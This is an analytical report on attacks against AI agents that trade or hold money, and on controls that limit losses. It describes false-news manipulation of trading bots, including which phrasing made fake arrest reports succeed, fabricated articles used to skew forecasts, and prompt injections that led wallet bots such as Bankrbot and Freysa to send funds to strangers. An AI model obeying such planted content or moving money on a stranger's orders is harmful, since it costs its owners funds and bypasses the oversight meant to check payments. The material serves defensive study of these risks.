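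False news can change many of a trading agent's decisions without reducing its return much. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrote real Bitcoin news and learned from the agent's reactions which changes worked. Over 60 days it altered 16 of the agent's decisions, but the return fell only from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three cruder methods altered fewer decisions and happened to raise the return, in one case to 52.7%. The program also changed the agent's instructions to encourage habits such as overconfidence. An outsider usually can't do that, but the program still altered 14 decisions without it.

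A bot's returns over one short period are therefore a poor measure of its vulnerability. An attacker cares more about whether a false report makes the bot trade in the intended direction, because the attacker can then trade ahead of the bot.

### False reports against injected orders

In an October 2026 study, Wang and Saxena directly compared false information with prompt injection by testing a simple trading agent on 15 American stocks, over roughly 10,000 decisions including follow-up tests. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model. False information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time. Injected instructions changed it 14% of the time, or 16% when excluding injections that tried to misuse tools the agent did not have.

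A false report does not conflict with the agent's task the way an order to ignore the operator's instructions does, because the operator has told the agent to trade on news. Two short false reports, one about an arrested chief executive and one about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Hiding a false report among 240 other headlines did not weaken its effect, although none of those headlines contradicted it.

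The wording also mattered. In a test on a single stock, removing the named source or the urgent phrasing from the report of the arrest cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. A filter can't simply block such phrasing, because real breaking news uses it too.

The results also support keeping a bot's positions private. Invented technical indicators changed the agent's decision 91% of the time when it would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% of the time when it was about to buy. An attacker who can see what a bot holds and how it has traded can guess which kind of false report will work.

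Using a better model only partly protected against false reports. In the main tests, the researchers put the false report in a block marked as adversarial. They then showed four models their 12 strongest reports about events as ordinary headlines.

| Model | Decisions changed, marked report | Decisions changed, ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
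| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked immune only because of the marking or the report's position in the text. GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the study, changed its decision in 45% of a separate set of tests with marked reports. The study did not include the leading models of late 2026, which may be more sceptical. But even a more intelligent model has to check another source to find out whether an executive was arrested this morning, and a true report of an arrest also has no confirmation when it first appears.

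The financial results are much less dramatic than the success rates. A false report typically made the agent commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend, but a single report left it slightly better off on average, by $30 after false good news and $125 after false bad news, because later market movements had a larger effect than the report. Over two months, daily false good news earned it an average of $1,309 more than normal trading because prices happened to rise, while daily false bad news cost it $309.

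Wang and Saxena estimated an attacker's profit but did not measure it. By their estimate, one agent's order would move the price of a thinly traded stock enough to be worth $5 to $20 to an attacker. Making around $10,000 would therefore take about 1,000 agents reading the same feed, as well as the capital to trade ahead of them. It is becoming more plausible that so many agents would read one feed. Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their brokerage accounts in 2026, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. With the invented token above, one bot was enough because its order equaled a fifth of the dollars in the pool.

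### Checking a report before trading

A bot can check a report against other evidence, but some ways of doing this work better than others. In Wang and Saxena's tests, using three AI analysts that reported separately to a fourth reduced the success rate of false reports from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated one another instead, the rate was 74%, because they came to agree on the false report. Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of recent price history, which reduced altered decisions from 16 to 11.

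Counting the articles that report a claim is a poor way to check it, since an attacker can publish several. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested language models that forecast events from news. Five invented articles raised one model's estimate of the chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. A prediction market put the chance at 9%. A bot that traded on the model's forecast would have bought almost any contract the attacker wanted to sell.

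A list of approved publishers reduced the share of reversed forecasts from 74% to 14% when the invented articles came from obscure sources. When the articles falsely carried the names of approved publishers, the share was 77%. Such a list therefore helps only if the software checks where an article came from. A bot that reads X would need to check which account posted a message rather than rely on a name in the text. Even this check would have failed against the hijacked Associated Press account.

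### Why a real case would be hard to find

A payment ordered through a public reply, like the ones from Grok's wallet, leaves the recipient's address on the ledger, but an attacker who uses false news appears there only as one of many people who bought a token early and sold it after it rose. The false post may look like an honest mistake, and the bot's trade may look like bad judgment.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found that studies of the data these agents receive generally don't record which inputs went into each decision and where they came from. If commercial bots don't record this either, an operator who loses money can't tell from the bot's records which post caused the trade, or whether any post did.

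The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Cases may also be lacking simply because the attack requires money, a suitable market and a good guess about what the bot will do, while the people who took money from Grok's wallet and Lobstar Wilde needed only to write a message.

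## Spending limits, approvals and who bears the loss

An operator can limit how much money a bot can move in a single bad decision. Such limits matter because the operator cannot stop strangers from writing to the bot, and no model resists every message. Bankr, whose bot carried out the payment orders from Grok's account, now puts fixed dollar limits on its users' wallets. xAI's Grok Bot, an agent that can shop online, relies more on the owner's approval.

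### Checks in ordinary code

Before the wallet service signs a transfer, a program can compare the amount and recipient in the model's tool call with the operator's rules. Let a be the amount, S the total sent over the past 24 hours, L the limit for one payment and D the limit for one day. The program lets the payment through only if

a ≤ L and S + a ≤ D

If the operator has set up a recipient allowlist, the recipient must also be on it.

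A spending limit works even when an attacker has completely fooled the model, because the check compares the payment with the limit and doesn't use the attacker's message. A limit would still have restricted the payout when a message misled Freysa about what its tools did.

The model must not be able to change the spending rules. If it has a tool for raising its own limit, an attacker can get it to raise the limit before taking the money. Bankr lets users change wallet limits only after they log in to its website, so a program with only an API key can't change them. Circle emails the owner a code to confirm each rule, which helps only if the agent can't read that inbox.

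A daily spending limit may not prevent a theft, but it reduces the loss. If a thief can keep ordering payments and nobody notices for T full days, a daily limit of D allows a loss of up to D × (T + 1). If the limit is $500 and the operator notices after three days, the thief can take at most $2,000, whereas without a limit the thief can take everything in the wallet.

### Bankr's limits and defaults

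Bankr's help page *Protecting Your Account* lists five controls that apply to a wallet no matter how its owner uses it. The last column gives the main inconvenience of each.

| Control | Default | What it does | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Off | Blocks every outgoing payment | The wallet can't pay anyone until the owner lifts the pause |
| Daily limit | $500 | Rejects a payment that would take the 24-hour total above the limit | The owner must log in to allow a larger total |
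| Per-transaction limit | $500 | Rejects any larger payment | The owner must log in to allow a large purchase |
| Permitted recipients | Off | Blocks transfers to addresses that are not on a list | A new recipient has to wait, by default for 24 hours |
| Block on arbitrary contract calls | Off | Blocks custom instructions to programs on the blockchain, but not ordinary swaps | Some less common services stop working |

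The two spending limits protect the most people because they apply unless the owner changes them. The 3 billion DRB that left Grok's wallet in May 2026 had a quoted value of about $174,000, roughly 350 times the $500 limit. Under that limit, Bankr's program would have rejected the order instead of reducing it to $500. The attacker could then have asked for less, but stealing the same amount at $500 a day would have taken almost a year.

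It isn't clear when Bankr introduced these limits. BeInCrypto does not list them among the changes Bankr made after the theft. Since the transfer in May went through, the limits either came later or didn't cover Grok's wallet at the time.

As long as both limits are $500, the per-transaction limit adds no protection, because a single payment can use up the day's allowance. It becomes useful when an owner raises the daily limit. An owner who spends up to $5,000 a day in small amounts can keep the $500 limit on each payment, so a thief would need at least ten payments to take the full $5,000.

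A dollar limit also depends on the price the program uses. If a wallet holds an obscure memecoin, a thief might sell enough of it to push the price down, and then withdraw many more tokens under the same $500 limit. An operator can prevent this by limiting the number of tokens as well as their value.

The switch that disables orders from X replies would have stopped both thefts from Grok's wallet. With it on, the owner can still give orders in private but loses the convenience that made Bankrbot popular. BeInCrypto describes it as a setting for each account, so it doesn't help an owner who has never heard of the wallet. The help page doesn't list the switch among the wallet controls.

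Bankr has separate controls for API keys, which let other software use a wallet. A new key is read-only unless its owner allows transactions, according to Bankr's instructions for developers. A read-only key lets a bot check prices and balances but not spend money. An owner who allows payments can restrict the key to certain recipients or internet addresses. A payment must satisfy both the key's rules and the wallet's. If someone steals a key, Bankr advises the owner to pause the wallet, cancel the key, create a new one, and check recent transactions before lifting the pause.

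### How Grok Bot asks for approval

Dollar limits help less with shopping, where even a small payment can be for the wrong thing. A person can check the details before the payment goes through.

The crypto payments company MoonPay added its payment tool, PayBox, to the Grok chatbot on 31 August 2026. *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Grok prepares each transaction and the user approves it with a passkey, a login credential that usually stays on the user's own device. If Bankr had required this approval for Grok's wallet, the attacker's Morse code would have produced only a request, and nobody at xAI would have had a reason to approve it.

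Grok Bot is a separate product from the chatbot. It runs on a cloud computer, where it can browse websites and use apps its owner has connected. When the owner is ready to buy something, the bot shows an order card with the shop, the items, the delivery address, the payment method and the total. The owner then presses a button to pay. xAI's *Message and collaborate*, a guide last updated in November 2026, adds that only a bot's owner can pay for its orders.

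Grok Bot can pay without asking its owner each time. Owners can save a card in Vault, where the bot keeps logins and payment details. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the bot can see a saved card's number and security code and enter them at checkout. xAI advises owners who want to approve every payment not to save a card.

Another check, Auto Review, looks at each action before the bot takes it and decides whether to ask the owner. It is on by default and doesn't count text from an email or a web page as the owner's request. However, Auto Review also relies on a model, and xAI tells owners to use it alongside narrow permissions, not in place of them. Adding a second model makes the bot harder to fool, but it can't provide the guarantee that a fixed limit does.

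A single-use card reduces what a mistake can cost. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes the cards that the payments company Stripe offers to agents such as OpenClaw through Link, its digital wallet. The agent sends a request that explains the purchase. After the owner approves it on a website or phone, Link gives the agent a card number that works once. Link can restrict this number to a certain amount, currency and merchant, and the agent never sees the owner's real card.

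In the Columbia experiment with the fictitious refrigerator, such a card would have blocked the hostile site's charge unless the owner had approved that merchant, and would have limited any charge to the approved amount.

At launch, every Link request needed the owner's approval. Stripe planned to let owners set spending limits and choose when an agent could pay by itself. That would save them time, but their protection would then depend on the limits they chose.

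### Musk's Lego order

On 11 October 2026 Elon Musk, who controls xAI, told his more than 240 million followers on X that he had asked Grok Bot to find and order Lego Star Wars sets for young children. He included a screenshot of the completed order, which came to $241.34. According to Ginzburg (2026), in ynet's Hebrew-language report *Musk Asked Grok to Order Lego for Him, and Exposed His Personal Details*, the screenshot showed a delivery address in Austin, Texas, a separate billing address, an email address, the order number and the last four digits of an American Express card. Both ynet and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Trolled and Mocked Online After He 'Doxxes Himself'* (2026) report that Musk denied the delivery address was his home.

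In *Brain Genius Elon Musk Posts Private Info To X App*, Marquis (2026) emphasised the email address and the four card digits. Those digits are not enough to buy anything, but some companies use them to check a caller's identity, and a fraudster can quote them in a fake bank message.

Musk published these details himself, so the episode is not evidence that anyone manipulated Grok Bot. But his post showed strangers that he used an agent that could shop, and it gave them an email address. If an agent reads that inbox, they also know where to send a prompt injection.

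That weekend Musk also encouraged users to upload a photo of their credit card to the chat and let Grok find the best deal and place the order. Ginzburg notes that xAI's privacy policy allows the company to keep uploaded images and use them to train models, and that xAI warns users against giving Grok sensitive information. xAI's guide to Grok Bot now provides a secure form for card details and tells users to keep them out of the chat. OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* tells ChatGPT users not to upload card numbers or security codes.

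Giving a bot a photo of a credit card is much riskier than giving it a single-use card. The number can work at many shops, up to the credit limit, until the owner cancels the card. The photo may also stay in the conversation, where a later prompt injection could get the model to pass on the number.

Ginzburg points out that the screenshot doesn't show whether Musk approved the payment or Grok Bot placed the order by itself. xAI's guides describe both possibilities. With an order card, Musk would have had to press a button, but Grok Bot could have paid with a card saved in Vault without him pressing anything.

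### Whether strangers can command Grok Bot

Unlike Bankrbot, Grok Bot is not designed to take orders from public replies. Its owner gives it orders in its own app or in X Chat, X's messaging service. But strangers' posts can still reach the model. On 29 August, xAI announced that owners could connect their X accounts, which lets the bot search posts and read the owner's timeline and mentions (Tech Dev Notes, *Grok Bot works with X*, 2026). The connection does not let the bot post, according to Blotato, which sells social media tools.

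A stranger could therefore put an injection in a post that mentions the owner and wait for the bot to read it. The injection would have to fool the model and get past Auto Review. If the owner has not saved a card, they would also have to approve the purchase. The thief would then need a shop that delivers to their address or a website that takes the money directly. Either is more work than giving a blockchain address, and leaves the owner with a charge they can dispute.

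By early December 2026, nobody seems to have reported a theft through Grok Bot. This is weak evidence of safety, because the product is new and a small unwanted purchase might go unnoticed.

At least one bot has leaked financial information. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reports that chief executive Shane Mac connected Grok Bot to a bank account, and that his balances and spending then appeared in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. This happened because his agents shared one cloud computer. xAI warns that all of a user's bots share files and logged-in browser sessions, so separate bots are not a security boundary.

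Owners can also share a bot with their colleagues. According to xAI, anyone in a Slack channel with one of these Team Bots can give it work, and the apps and files its owner added are available in every colleague's chat. Colleagues can't pay for its orders, but they could still ask for information the owner didn't mean to share.

### Small wallets

An operator can also limit a loss by keeping little money within the bot's reach. Bankr recommends a separate account for each autonomous agent, so that a stolen key exposes only that agent's wallet. On Base, it suggests keeping 0.01 to 0.05 ETH for network fees, plus whatever the owner needs for trading.

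How much to keep there depends on how often the owner is willing to refill the wallet. Suppose the bot spends s dollars a day, each refill takes c dollars' worth of the owner's time, and the chance of a theft on any day is q. If the owner refills the wallet to B dollars whenever it runs out, and thieves wait until it is full, the expected daily cost is about

qB + cs/B

The combined cost of refills and expected theft is lowest when a bot's balance is topped up to B = √(cs/q), where c is the cost per refill, s is daily spending and q is the daily risk of theft. For a bot that spends $50 a day, with a $2 refill cost and a 0.1% daily risk of theft, the best amount is about $316, which lasts about six days. A larger balance also attracts more theft attempts, so the best amount for a publicly announced bot is probably lower.

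The owner has to approve refills of the wallet, because if a program tops it up automatically whenever it is empty, a thief can keep emptying it.

Gifts and trading fees can fill a small wallet, as happened with Lobstar Wilde and Grok. An operator can have an ordinary program move anything above a set balance to a wallet the bot can't use. That would have moved Lobstar Wilde's 52 million tokens out of its reach before it could give them away. But it might also have reduced the public's interest, much of which came from watching a bot control a fortune.

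### Separating the bot that posts from the one that pays

An operator can have one model talk to the public and give wallet access only to a separate program that never reads public posts. A stranger who tricks the first model may get an embarrassing reply, but no money.

How the posting model and the paying model are connected matters as much as keeping them separate. Grok and Bankrbot were already separate, but money still left the wallet because Bankrbot treated what Grok wrote as orders. If the posting model can send free text to the paying model, an attacker can use it to pass on a prompt injection.

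A narrow link between the model that posts and the program that pays is safer. If a bot gives prizes for completing tasks, for example, the model could fill in a form with the task number and the winner's account. An ordinary program would then look up the prize, check that nobody has already received it, and make the payment. The model never chooses an amount. An attacker could still persuade it to name the wrong winner, but could not win more than one prize per task. The drawback is that the bot can no longer make unplanned gifts.

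The two parts also need separate logins and preferably separate computers. Mac's leak showed why using two of Grok Bot's agents would not be enough.

### Which control fits which case

The table shows which control would have helped most in each earlier case and experiment, and what could still have been lost. The amounts for limits assume Bankr's current $500 defaults.

| Case | Control | Remaining loss |
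|---|---|---|
| Freysa's first round, 2024 | A cap on each payment | One small payment for each successful message |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | Approval outside the dashboard, or a daily limit | With the limit alone, up to $500 a day |
| Grok's wallet, March 2025 and May 2026 | No orders from X replies, or an empty recipient list | None by this route |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | A cap on each payment | The intended gift of about $310 |
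| The 14 Bankr wallets, May 2026 | A daily limit and a recipient list, if the thief had to go through Bankr | With the limit alone, up to $7,000 a day in total; with stolen private keys, everything |
| Bot with a false memory (experiment) | A recipient list, or separate memories for each user | With separate memories, a user can still deceive the bot about that user's own payments |
| Invented refrigerator (experiment) | A single-use card with limits on amount and merchant | The approved amount, if the owner approved the merchant |
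| False news (simulations) | A cap on each trade, and a check of where a report came from | Losses on smaller trades |

Many of these bots could have had a per-payment cap without changing what they did for the public. AIXBT's 55.5 ETH tip was about 210 times Bankr's $500 limit, and Lobstar Wilde's usual gifts were below that limit.

Lists of approved recipients stop more thefts but suit fewer bots. A list would have suited Grok's unused wallet, but it would have prevented Lobstar Wilde's gifts to strangers.

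Whether Bankr's limits could have protected the 14 wallets depends on the cause of the theft, which is disputed. A thief with the private keys could have sent transfers straight to the network, which doesn't enforce those limits. If the thief had copied login sessions, the limits would have held only if the thief couldn't also use those sessions to change them.

### Careless approval

People who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them. Grok Bot's approval cards can include an "Always allow" button, which saves a rule so that similar actions no longer need approval. The button reduces interruptions, but an owner who presses it out of impatience may allow more than intended. xAI recommends short, narrow rules and warns against broad ones.

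An approval request can also be misleading. With Link, the agent supplies the context explaining a purchase to the owner. If a hostile website has fooled the agent, that context may repeat false information from the site. The owner therefore needs to see the merchant and amount recorded by the payment system, as well as the agent's description.

Requiring the owner to approve payments helps a lot, even if the owner sometimes approves them without reading. Suppose an announced bot receives 1,500 hostile messages, and 0.2% of them get the model to request a bad payment, or about three requests. Without an approval step, at least one bad payment would go through with 95% probability. With an owner who approves one request in ten without reading it, that probability falls to about 26%. An owner who reads the first bad request can also pause the wallet before the next one.

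Approval also takes time. When a scheduled task needs approval from Grok Bot's owner, the request expires after 30 minutes, so a purchase at three in the morning will probably not happen. This is safer than paying without approval, but it defeats the purpose of an agent meant to act while its owner sleeps.

### Stolen logins and lost safeguards

Limits also fail if an intruder can change them. AIXBT's operator said an intruder had accessed the bot's dashboard. If that dashboard had also controlled spending limits and approvals, the intruder could have raised the limit and approved payments. Requiring approval with a passkey on the owner's phone is safer because the intruder would also have to control the phone.

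Bankr's wallets have a related weakness because users can log in to its website with their X account. Someone who takes over that account could try to raise the limits before ordering a payment. The 24-hour wait for new recipients gives the owner time to notice. Removing the recipient list or raising a limit should also take a day, for the same reason. Lowering a limit or pausing the wallet should take effect immediately.

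A safeguard can also disappear without any intruder. Bankr's agent lost its rule to ignore Grok's replies when Bankr rewrote it. A spending limit in the wallet service is more durable because developers can replace the agent without changing the limit. But someone may eventually rewrite the wallet service too, so an operator should test the limit after each update, for example by ordering a payment slightly above it to another wallet the operator owns and checking that the payment fails.

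### Who paid for the thefts

Bankr promised full refunds to the owners of the 14 wallets but does not seem to have published how much it has paid. A promise like this gives a company a good reason to set strict limits by default, because it will have to cover losses caused by customers' careless settings.

The attacker repaid most of the loss from Grok's wallet. Formally, the loss fell on the owner of the wallet, which was tied to xAI's account, but Bankr negotiated the return and DRB's holders argued over the remaining 20%. Nobody had agreed in advance who was responsible for the wallet, which Bankr's software had created without xAI's involvement.

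AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde lost money from wallets their operators had chosen to connect to them, and no outside company offered to replace the money.

### Customers of trading agents

Customers generally bear the losses when they use trading agents that companies offer to the public. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed the published terms of five platforms in August 2026 and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for trades their agents make, and Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit the agents. Public makes customers solely responsible for checking an agent's instructions before they activate it. Composer, an AI trading service that SoFi offers, lets customers test their rules on past prices but doesn't guarantee future results.

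Robinhood's safeguards would still help to limit or explain a loss. Customers put money for the agent in a separate account, receive a notification of every trade, and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with what the agent did, which could help to distinguish a misunderstood order from a bad one, but Robinhood doesn't promise compensation for either in its terms.

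In the United States, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) does not cover an agent's bad trade at a brokerage firm that is still in business. SIPC protects customers when a firm fails and their assets are missing, up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash.

Finder reports that regulators, and more recently Congress, have been asking about agents that misread an instruction and act before anyone can stop them. Until regulators or Congress set a rule, the outcome of many of these disputes will depend on terms the companies wrote themselves.

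Card payments offer more protection, but that protection may not cover an agent's mistakes. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use by someone with the cardholder's actual or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. The owner has a strong claim if a hostile website steals a card number from an agent and uses it elsewhere. The claim is much weaker if the agent buys the wrong Lego set with a card its owner gave it for shopping, especially if the owner pressed a button with the total on it.
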